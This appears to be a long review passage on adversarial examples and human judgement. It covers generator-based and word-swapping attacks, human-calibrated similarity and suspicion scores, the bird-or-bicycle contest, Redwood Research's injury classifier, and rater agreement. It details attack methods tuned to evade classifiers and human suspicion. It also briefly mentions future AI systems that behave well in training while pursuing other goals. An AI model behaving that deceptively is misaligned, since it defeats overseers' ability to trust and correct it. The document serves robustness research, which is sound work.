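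In adversarial testing, people may still judge examples only after the search has ended. For *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), ten students ranked and scored 140 adversarial images from seven methods against their originals. They preferred the images from the new method, ARGUS, which did not use their answers to produce them.

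## The view that automated scores should choose, with people setting and checking them

A search for adversarial examples may go through far more candidates than people could look at. SememePSO, one of the word-swapping attacks that Mozes and colleagues tested, needed about 141,000 queries per successful review. An automated score can rate every candidate. If the score is differentiable, the search can also calculate which small change to the input would improve it most, which no person could work out by eye. A fixed score also gives the same input the same value every time, so two research groups can apply the same limit and compare their attacks.

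Under this view, people still provide the judgements that determine what the score measures or where its cut-off lies, and they check a sample of what the search returns. A few thousand judgements can then be enough for millions of decisions. But the search tends to find inputs unlike the ones people rated when the score was set, and the score may be wrong about those inputs.

### Searching inside a generator

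One way to keep a search realistic is to let it choose only among the outputs of a model that generates realistic inputs. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this for handwritten digits, photographs and sentences:

1. They trained a generator G on unlabelled examples, so that it turned a list of random numbers z (a latent vector) into a new digit, photograph or sentence.
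2. They trained a second network, the inverter I, to do the reverse and find the latent vector for an existing input x.
3. The search drew random vectors close to I(x), G turned each one into an input, and the target model f labelled it.
4. If no label changed, the search widened its range and drew again. Once some labels did change, it kept the candidate whose vector lay closest to the starting point.

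In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\,\lVert \tilde z - I(x)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

This formula does not measure realism directly. Realism has to come from the generator, and the distance only keeps the result similar to the original.

The search generates too many candidates for a person to judge each one. For images, it drew 5,000 vectors each time it widened its range by 0.01. The adversarial digits for LeNet, an early neural network for reading handwriting, lay 1.61 from their starting points on average. Reaching that distance takes about 160 widenings and 800,000 candidate digits for a single adversarial example. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times as fast.

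Zhao and colleagues checked the examples with people afterwards, in a small study they called a pilot. They showed participants adversarial versions of 20 digits and collected 13 responses to each question. Participants thought that 71% of the digits made to fool LeNet looked handwritten, and 88% of those made to fool a weaker classifier. Participants also found the changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. For text, the study used 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question. Participants judged 78% or 86% of the altered sentences grammatical, depending on the target model.

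These questions cover realism and similarity but not label validity, where the method is weakest. For a classifier that separates churches from towers, the search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or changing a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, the classifier may not have made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed small changes would preserve the class, and that large ones might not.

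Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dealt with the label inside the search. Their generator takes a class as well as a latent vector, so it can produce a new "3" without starting from an existing one. They had access to the target model's internals and could follow gradients instead of drawing at random. The search minimises

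$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}}\mid g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl(|z_i - z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\bigr)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_{\text{source}}\mid g)$$

where g is the generated image. The first term falls as the target model f becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second keeps each of the m latent numbers within about ε of a random starting value, because otherwise the search might return the same image every time. The third uses another classifier, c, which was trained alongside the generator, and rewards images that c still assigns to the intended class.

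Song and colleagues then asked five crowd workers to label each image, with a button for images that were not legitimate or fitted no class, and took the majority vote. They did this for 1,000 images per digit for each of two classifiers with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee protection against pixel changes up to a fixed size. All the images fooled the classifier by construction. Workers gave the intended label to 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other.

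Results for the digit 1 were much worse than the averages, with workers giving the intended label to only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. No other digit fell below 80%. The search rewarded images that the second classifier still recognised as a 1, so either the other terms in the search outweighed this reward or the second classifier was fooled too. Without the workers' labels, the researchers would have counted these images as successes even though people did not see a 1 in about half of them.

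They also tested realism by showing workers a real image and a constructed one and asking them to pick out the constructed one. They compared their method with projected gradient descent, raising its pixel limit until it succeeded about as often as their own. Workers picked out the pixel attack's images 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other, against 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated images. The generated images were therefore harder to spot, but workers still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A comparison with real digits can't separate the generator's flaws from the damage done by the attack, whereas the baseline that Poursaeed and colleagues used can.

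### Cut-offs taken from surveys

Most attacks on text start from an existing sentence and swap words, so they need a rule for which swaps to allow. The usual rule compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. TextFooler accepted a substitute if its similarity to the original word was at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but used people to set the cut-offs.

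In their first survey, people rated how far they agreed that replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. The researchers plotted the average rating against cosine similarity and chose a cut-off of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they ran the attack at five cut-offs for whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per setting. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. A grammar checker rejected any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

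The effect on the attack was drastic:

| Texts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Meaning preserved, before (1 to 5) | Meaning preserved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
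| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

One review praised a film for "some clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens", while the stricter attack changed it to "clever traits", which also fooled the classifier. The stricter attack failed on most reviews, producing 825 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, compared with 7,382 for the original TextFooler.

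Morris and colleagues tested whether a stronger search would find more valid examples by substituting the one from GENETIC. Under the strict cut-offs, this raised the success rate on single sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while using 4,432 queries per attack instead of 27. The classifier (BERT, a language model from 2018) was therefore fairly robust to synonym swaps that people accept, and the original success rates mostly reflected lenient rules.

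The word-similarity cut-off reduced attack success more than the sentence-similarity cut-off did. When the researchers removed the word cut-off and kept the other two checks, success climbed back to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the sentence cut-off raised it only to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference. Even at 0.98, the sentence cut-off evidently lets through many swaps that people would reject as synonyms.

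People here set a standard for meaning, and realism improved as a by-product. When people judged whether a sentence was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time with the original attack and 58.8% with the stricter one. Still, a survey about realism might have led to different cut-offs, or to the choice of a different score.

Later work supports the finding that the rules matter more than the search. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) changed TextFooler so that it always compared a candidate with the original text. With that change and some extra training data for the target model, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 16.1% in one test and from 90.5% to 13.7% in another. Because these results combine both measures, they don't show how much each contributed. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial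 Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, part of the documentation for a widely used attack toolkit, now recommends cut-offs derived from human evaluation.

A cut-off treats every example above it as equally good, but some researchers prefer to keep improving the examples. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) observed that as an ordinary search gets closer to fooling the model, the number of changed words rises quickly and the similarity to the original drops. Their attack, HydraText, therefore tries to fool the model, change few words and stay close in meaning all at once. They reported success rates competitive with five other attacks, and a human study in which the results were harder to tell from human writing. But no person sets the balance between these goals, so the method still depends on the similarity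 score being right.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Instead of choosing a cut-off for an existing score, researchers can fit a new one to people's answers. The answers are often choices between two inputs, and the standard way to convert choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each input i a score s_i and assumes that people prefer i to j with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

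In an invented example, people see three altered photographs two at a time and pick the more realistic one, with 30 answers for each pair. They prefer A to B 20 times, B to C 20 times, and A to C 24 times. If C's score is set to 0, the best fit is 0.69 for B and 1.39 for A. A's lead over B is 0.69, which the formula converts to a probability of two thirds, or 20 out of 30. Its lead over C is 1.39, which gives 80%, or 24 out of 30. Real answers don't fit this neatly, so the fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

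Researchers can score pictures that nobody has compared by replacing the separate numbers with a model s(x) that computes a score from the picture. They train it to minimise −log P for each choice people made, so that preferred pictures score higher than rejected ones. If the model is a neural network, the score is differentiable and an attack can follow its gradient.

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 1.39 doesn't mean that A looks real. Researchers have to include real photographs in the comparisons to find out where they fall on the scale. The model also can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different flaw.

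The best-known score of this type for images is LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018). People saw a small image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS predicts these choices by passing pictures through a trained image classifier and comparing what happens inside it:

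$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw})\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

At each layer l of the classifier and each position (h, w), ŷ is the list of the network's activations, scaled to a standard length. H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. The weights w_l determine how much each kind of feature counts, and the researchers fitted them to people's choices. The fitting follows the same principle as Bradley-Terry, but uses a small extra network to convert the two distances into a predicted choice. Comparing images this way makes LPIPS far less sensitive to a one-pixel shift than a pixel-by-pixel distance is.

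Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance of this kind as the limit in adversarial training. Their version joins all the scaled activations into one long list φ(x) and takes the straight-line distance between two lists. One of their attacks maximises

$$L(\tilde x, y) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2-\epsilon\bigr)$$

The attack's objective combines the target model's loss on the altered picture with a penalty for perceptual distance. The penalty is zero below a distance of ε and grows above it at a rate set by λ. The altered picture may therefore contain any combination of shifted pixels, new colours or faint noise, as long as its features stay close to those of the original. Adversarial training on such pictures needs a faster approximation of the attack, because the search must run for every training example.

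In a study with human participants, the distance correlated well with how perceptible people found the changes made by various attacks. The researchers then tested the trained models on five attacks not used in training, including pixel changes of limited size, recolouring and stAdv-style spatial distortion. When a picture counted as correctly classified only if the model withstood all five, their models were more than twice as accurate as the next best. This is the strongest result for the view that automated scores should choose, because a limit based on perceived similarity protected against changes that no one had specified in advance. The result dates from 2021 and concerns image classifiers. The distance measures closeness to an original, which a picture generated from scratch does not have.

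### A suspicion score for text

The closest equivalent for apparent realism in text is a score that predicts how suspicious a sentence will seem to a reader who sees it alone. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, fitted such a score to ratings of 3,015 sentences from film reviews, some original and some altered by one of four attacks. Raters used a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original sentences averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42.

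The best predictor averaged the outputs of two models. One was BERT, trained on the sentences, and the other used 322 numerical features, such as the share of changed words, counts of grammatical errors and a suspicion rating from the language model GPT-4. On 315 held-out sentences, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.515 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was lower for some attacks, at 0.37 for texts altered by TextFooler and 0.15 for those altered by BAE.

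Even this rough score improved the attack. Tonni and colleagues added a rule to TextFooler that rejected any candidate with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. They tried it on 61 texts that had exceeded this limit and found less suspicious versions for at least 42. After further filtering, they showed raters 23 pairs, each with an ordinary TextFooler sentence and its new version, and asked which one a human had written. The majority chose the new version in 18 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred experiments. Average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26 on the five-point scale.

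For some new versions, the predicted suspicion was well below that of the original human-written sentence. Tonni and colleagues considered this implausible, since swapping words is unlikely to make a sentence more human, and they discarded the extreme cases. The drop from 42 texts to 23 suggests that nearly half of the search's results had implausibly low scores. The 18 wins out of 23 therefore describe only the results that remained after sensible but rather heavy filtering.

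### When the search exploits the score

Those discarded sentences illustrate the main objection to choosing examples with a fixed score. Every fitted score has errors, and most do little harm as long as inputs arrive at random. But a search for high-scoring inputs moves towards whatever the score overrates, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well and looks wrong. A score based on a neural network is especially vulnerable, because these searches were designed to fool neural networks.

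In one sentence that survived the filter, for example, a reviewer complained of something that could make Jackie Chan's action sequences "boring". TextFooler changed the word to "uninspiring", with a predicted suspicion of 3.17. The search with the suspicion rule replaced "boring" with "tedium", and the predicted suspicion was 2.38, lower than the original sentence's 2.51. Yet raters preferred "uninspiring" by three votes to two. The vote was close, but "tedium" is plainly worse grammatically, because it is a noun in place of an adjective. Song and colleagues' failed 1s may be a similar case in images.

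The usual reply is to collect new human answers on what the search produces, refit the score and search again. In the invented example with three photographs, suppose a search finds a picture D with a predicted score of 2.5, above A's 1.39, but people comparing the two prefer D in only 2 of 30 trials. Refitting puts D at about −1.25, below all the others, and if the score comes from a model, similar pictures should drop as well. The next search then has to find a different weakness in the score. Each round requires more answers, but people spend their time on inputs that the search exploits rather than on a random sample.

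Morris and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. Their whole-sentence survey used texts that the attack had produced at each cut-off, so the final value of 0.98 already reflected what the search would do under that limit. A single number is easier to correct this way than a score with hundreds of features or millions of parameters, which can be wrong in many more ways. Tonni and colleagues did not refit their score on the output of the constrained search.

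Their results also suggest that a score needs ratings of ordinary text as well as of the search's latest output. A predictor trained only on ratings of TextFooler's sentences had a correlation of just 0.04 with people's ratings of other TextFooler sentences, while one trained only on ratings of unaltered reviews reached 0.29 on the same test. Both figures are rough, because the test had only 63 sentences. A score trained only on altered sentences may learn to recognise particular flaws without learning what people accept as normal.

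## The view that an input's appearance should not decide whether it counts

The aim so far has been to keep adversarial examples that look real and drop the rest, whether people or automated scores choose them. Some researchers think this is a mistake when a model must never fail. They think an input counts, however strange it looks, if its correct answer is clear and the model gets it wrong.

### The worst-case argument

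Attackers need natural-looking inputs only when a person will see them in time to object. A thief with a stolen phone doesn't face that risk, and neither does someone sending requests to a fully automated service. If developers train only on examples that raters accept as real, these attackers can use whatever the raters rejected. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, pointed out that most research had concentrated on small modifications, although real attackers are often not limited to them.

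A formula makes the argument more exact. Let V be the set of all inputs whose correct answer is clear to people, and let fail(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Developers who can't accept any failure want

$$\max_{x\in V}\ \mathrm{fail}(x) = 0$$

Removing the odd-looking inputs from V may lower this maximum from 1 to 0 but can never raise it. A realism filter can therefore hide a failure, but it can't reveal one that a complete search of V would miss. Nobody can search all of V, however, and in limited time a narrow search may find failures that a wide one would not. The formula defines which inputs matter to such developers without specifying where they should search first.

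Testing on random samples of realistic inputs isn't enough either, so developers who need very low failure rates have to search for failures. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary input in a million. A test on 100,000 such inputs would show no failures about 90% of the time, yet 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar imbalance, in which people might closely examine tens of thousands of a model's outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions once it is in use.

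### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest based on this idea. Defenders would submit image classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get each classifier's full code and parameters and could submit any picture, including photographs, 3D renderings, montages and the output of image generators.

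Several human judges would then say whether each picture was unambiguously a bird, unambiguously a bicycle, or unclear. An attack would succeed only if every judge named the same object and the classifier confidently named the other. This rule would exclude a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise. A crude rendering of a purple sparrow would count as long as all the judges saw a bird, because they would judge only what the picture shows, not how realistic it is.

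Requiring unanimity favours the defenders. If each of five judges has a 95% chance of calling a picture an obvious bird, all five will do so 77% of the time. At 80% per judge, the figure drops to 33%. Brown and Olsson wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, who could also appeal against the judges' verdict. An error on a picture that passes this rule is hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. But the contest would not have tested how classifiers handle doubtful pictures, which real systems also receive.

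A classifier could abstain on any picture an attacker sent. To stop defenders from submitting a classifier that always abstained, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. A single confident error would break a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. New entries also had to withstand every adversarial example that attackers had already submitted. Because people had to check the attacks, each team could send at most ten a day.

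The abstention rule makes odd-looking pictures much easier to handle. A classifier that detects that the purple sparrow differs from its training pictures can abstain without penalty, so it never has to recognise the bird. Attackers would then probably have moved towards pictures that classifiers do not flag as unusual. The contest might have rewarded a kind of realism after all, though one that depends on which pictures the classifier flags rather than on which ones look unusual to a person.

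The full contest apparently never began. It was to start once a defence had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up, two that changed pixels and one that shifted and rotated the picture. The organisers' project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results at 80% coverage, which means classifiers could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. An undefended network was right on 92.2% of the shifted and rotated pictures, but on only 1.6% and 4.0% of the pictures from the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every test.

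The organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that note to April 2020. In December 2025, the project's listing on Good First Issue, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, still showed the last code change as 17 September 2020.

The perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how a classifier would handle arbitrary pictures, since all three attacks only altered existing ones. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defences would fit these attacks and fail against others. The project page gives an example from a handwritten-digit version of the task, where a small network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 19.6% accuracy against one of the pixel attacks but fell to 0% against an attack that shifted and rotated the digits.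 The contest defined failure clearly but produced no evidence on whether any classifier could avoid it.

### A filter for injuries in fiction

Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried unrestricted attacks on text. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then had to reject any continuation that introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

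Contractors hired mainly through the companies Upwork and Surge labelled each snippet (the three sentences plus the continuation) as injurious, not injurious or unsure. In training, the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious. They trained a first classifier on 166,210 snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit one if they believed it was injurious and the classifier scored it below 0.05, where a low score means "probably harmless".
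2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these snippets. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and contractors labelled them again.
3. Contractors rewrote existing violent snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, starting with those that lowered it most.

A valid snippet had to follow format rules, such as those on length and the number of full stops, but it did not have to look like something a person might have written. The tool nudged contractors towards fluent text because its suggestions came from a language model that fills in blanks, but they were free to type anything.

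In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the researchers had considered a realism filter, which would have limited training to text that the story generator would actually produce. They decided against it partly because another constraint would have confused the contractors and reduced the amount of data. Ziegler's other reason was that a filter like this relies on the generator continuing to write as it does now. He worried about future systems that behave well in training while pursuing some other goal, and that might later produce exactly the strange text that gets past the classifier. He conceded that staying close to ordinary data helps with ordinary reliability, and that a program can screen out some text that is too weird.

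People were still needed to judge harm. A program can reword a sentence until the classifier accepts it, but a person then has to check that the new version still describes a character getting hurt. Ziegler noted that if another model could make this check, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

The researchers measured the effect of the training by timing contractors as they looked for new failures. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

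| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both conditions. The remaining failures also seemed less serious to a researcher who rated ten per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst for the first classifier ends with one character insisting he is fine and another telling him that the hand in question is "your only one". The worst for the final classifier only implies that a character's father has already died. Both read like ordinary fan fiction, so dropping the realism requirement did not by itself make every example look strange.

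### Second thoughts about the injury classifier

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The training had made the classifier more resistant to the attacks it used, but probably not to many others, and had not made it more reliable on ordinary stories.

The team's later checks gave even worse results. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly after snapping out a garbled list of patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below even the very strict cut-off of about 0.2% used in the team's final tests. Raters asked about realism would surely have rejected this example, yet it is a far clearer failure than the one about the dead father.

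The team also found that the classifier had barely learned its adversarial examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as harmless, although contractors had labelled most of them injurious. Much of the protection therefore came from the strict cut-off. The classifiers had 304 million parameters, which was small even for 2022, and larger ones would probably have learned more. The team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement, but didn't think the results showed that the approach fails, since better training choices might have improved them.

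The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so most of their examples were borderline. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have excluded many of these, since its judges had to agree unanimously that the answer was obvious. Ziegler later favoured something between the two rules, with a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a wider one for training to leave a margin of safety.

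The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. A classifier can learn to reject a certain kind of odd text without getting better at recognising injuries. The team thought more rounds of retraining would have helped, because the classifier would have rejected anything with those signs, forcing contractors to write examples indistinguishable from ordinary text. People who care about the worst case therefore have a good reason to want realistic examples too. But here the realism comes from repeated attack and retraining, so no one has to discard unrealistic examples, such as the exploding eyes, at the start.

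### When odd-looking examples are worth the effort

The usual reply to the worst-case argument is that training a model to handle inputs nobody will ever send may make it worse at handling the ones people do send. Whether a defence is worth having therefore depends on how common attackers are, as in Gilmer and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers.

The injury classifier showed no such loss. Adversarial examples replaced about 11% of its ordinary training data, and the final version wrongly rejected 24.5% of harmless snippets, compared with 25.5% before. Both versions missed two of 2,447 injurious snippets in a large test on ordinary stories, but two misses are too few to show much, as they are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. Rejecting a quarter of harmless continuations also hardly matters in this task, because a story can go on in many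 acceptable ways and the generator can write another continuation, whereas a spam filter that blocked a quarter of genuine emails would be useless.

The other part of the reply is that a person who reads every input will catch the odd ones. Putting both parts together, training on odd-looking attacks reduces the total harm if

$$q\,(1-h)\,K\,g \;>\; (1-q)\,c$$

Here q is the share of inputs that are odd-looking attacks, and h is the share of those attacks that a person stops. The training lowers the model's error rate on odd-looking attacks by g and raises its error rate on ordinary inputs by c. K is how many times worse a failure on an attack is than an ordinary error. The invented cases below all assume that q is one in a thousand, g is 50 percentage points, and c is one percentage point.

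| Case | h | K | Left side | Right side | Worth training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks, and failures are cheap | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | No |
| Nobody checks, and failures are very costly | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| A person stops 99% of the attacks, and failures are very costly | 99% | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | No |

The worst-case argument holds when K is so large that no saving in ordinary errors could make up for one failure. Very few attacks are then enough to justify the training, unless someone reliably intercepts them. For a system that sorts holiday photographs, K is probably close to 1, so the reply is clearly stronger.

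Developers can easily underestimate q. An attacker who discovers that garbled lists of watercraft get past a filter will send more of them, so the share of such inputs in last year's traffic is a poor guide to next year's. This is less of a problem when odd inputs arise only by accident, because the model's failures on them don't make them more frequent.

It is just as easy to overestimate h, because a person can stop an input only if they see it before it does damage and are paying attention. Any reader would notice the exploding eyes, but Redwood's classifier was meant for situations in which people can't read everything. Guards at the door with the face-recognition cameras, by contrast, would stop a visitor in a bizarre mask, so developers would do better to train on disguises that look like real faces.

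## How consistent and how biased raters are

All three views rely on people at some point, whether to choose candidates, check an automated score or confirm that a label still holds. People make mistakes in these tasks, some much easier to fix than others. The most detailed evidence for text comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues, who gave their questionnaire to 378 adults.

### What people noticed in altered reviews

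The researchers ran nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers for film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and service reviews (Yelp). No text was longer than 50 words. They recruited 200 participants through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and the other 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels.

| | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the expected label | 71.86% | 88.78% |
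| People called the text computer-altered | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Average clarity (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

People rejected the expected label for 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the untouched ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

The attacks differed a lot. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest replacement words, people gave the expected label only 55.4% of the time, hardly better than chance. Yet they suspected these texts less often than average (50.6% and 55.9%). A language model filling the blank in "a ___ film" may well pick a fluent word with the opposite meaning. A filter based on realism alone would favour these two attacks and add many wrongly labelled examples to the training set.

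In texts they already suspected, participants found 45.28% of the altered words when they could mark words freely and 52.38% when they had to mark exactly as many words as had been altered. The attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in those texts, so random marking would have found about a quarter of the altered words, roughly half as many as participants found.

The more words an attack changed, the more often people suspected the text and the less clear they found it. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the expected label. In more than a quarter of the answers about single altered texts, the attack had changed 35% to 40% of the words, so the 60.33% might be lower for an attacker who changes only a word or two. Differences in the number of changed words also complicate comparisons between attacks, because FGA, the attack people suspected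 least often (46.5%), never changed more than 20% of the words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised that people reported more grammar errors in texts they took for human writing than in texts they called altered. But the questionnaire asked whether a text *respects* grammar rules. If the reported "yes" answers are to that question, the finding reverses, and people called altered 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical but only 44.6% of those they found grammatical. This reading would also explain why BERTAttack had the fewest reported errors of any attack but the most when people compared its texts with the originals.

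### Why smaller studies looked more favourable

Dyrmishi and colleagues listed 15 earlier papers that introduced text attacks. Three consulted no people. Of those that reported the number of participants, one had 297 and the others had between 2 and 20.

A small panel makes results erratic but doesn't by itself make them favourable, and the questions probably mattered more. Only three of the 15 papers asked whether the text looked suspicious. Most asked people to label it, which is an easier test for many attacks to pass. Researchers also did not examine how the answers changed with the number of altered words.

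A comparison with Morris and colleagues supports this explanation, because their small panel gave nearly the same result as Dyrmishi's participants when asked the same question. Morris's ten participants distinguished real sentences from those of the original TextFooler 69.2% of the time. Dyrmishi's participants recognised 60.33% of the altered texts and 78.57% of the originals, an average of 69.5%.

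### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same item the same answer. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can look high when both give one answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

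Suppose two raters judge the same 100 texts and each calls 80 of them real. They agree that 68 are real and eight are altered, and disagree about the other 24, so their observed agreement is 76%. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.32, or only 0.25.

The two annotators in Woods and colleagues' study agreed on 68% of the pictures they both judged. They chose from three answers and picked "unchanged" about half the time. If both used the answers in similar proportions, they would agree on 37% to 50% of the pictures by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between about 0.36 and 0.49. Salamati and colleagues also tested agreement but did not report the numbers needed to correct for chance.

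Kappa handles two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, allows for more raters, missing answers and rating scales. Dyrmishi and colleagues reported neither, and their design would have made either difficult to calculate. Participants gave fewer than 2,000 verdicts of "human" or "computer-altered" on a pool of 3,168 altered texts, so most texts had one verdict or none. This is enough for reliable averages, but filtering texts requires a reliable verdict on each one.

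Low agreement can come from ambiguous images as well as careless raters. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits designed to be read differently by different people, and collected about six usable answers for each of nearly 20,000 images. If half the raters see a 4 and half see a 9, the disagreement is useful information about the image, which probably shouldn't go into a training set with either label.

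### Errors that more raters can and can't remove

High agreement isn't proof of accuracy either, because raters may all make the same mistake. A rater's error can be split into a part that is the rater's own, such as a slip of the mouse, and a part that other raters share, such as a common distrust of odd phrasing. Averaging over n raters reduces only the first part. If σ² is the variance of one rater's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two raters, then

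$$\text{variance of the average error}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ρ = 0, ten raters cut the variance to 10% of the original. With ρ = 0.3, three raters cut it to 53% and ten to 37%, and adding more raters cannot reduce it below 30%.

A shared bias also makes raters agree more, so kappa can't reveal it. To measure it, researchers need items whose true status they know, such as the original reviews, 21.43% of which people wrongly called altered.

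### Instructions, answer options and the mix of items

Some studies tell raters to look for alterations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people examples of clean and altered pictures, then asked them to identify the altered ones among 50 images of birds. These were ten photographs, each shown in a clean version and with four strengths of change. People noticed over 80% of the strongest changes, which moved each pixel by up to eight of 255 brightness levels. They noticed more than half of the changes of up to four levels, but did poorly with changes of up to one or two levels.

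Those rates probably overstate what an unsuspecting viewer would notice. Participants had seen examples of the damage and saw the same bird several times. Four in five pictures were altered, so always answering "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka wanted to show how visible each strength of attack can be, and did not test how the warning or the share of altered pictures affected the answers. In the first part of Dyrmishi's questionnaire, half of the texts were altered. In real use the share may be tiny, and raters who expect that will probably be far less suspicious.

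*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether the instructions affect people's answers. Participants saw abstract patterns that an image classifier confidently labels as everyday objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. One group guessed the machine's answer from a list of 48 labels, and another used the same list to say what the picture was. In the first group 88% of people matched the machine more often than chance, and in the second 90% did. The wording made almost no difference, although participants were choosing labels rather than judging realism.

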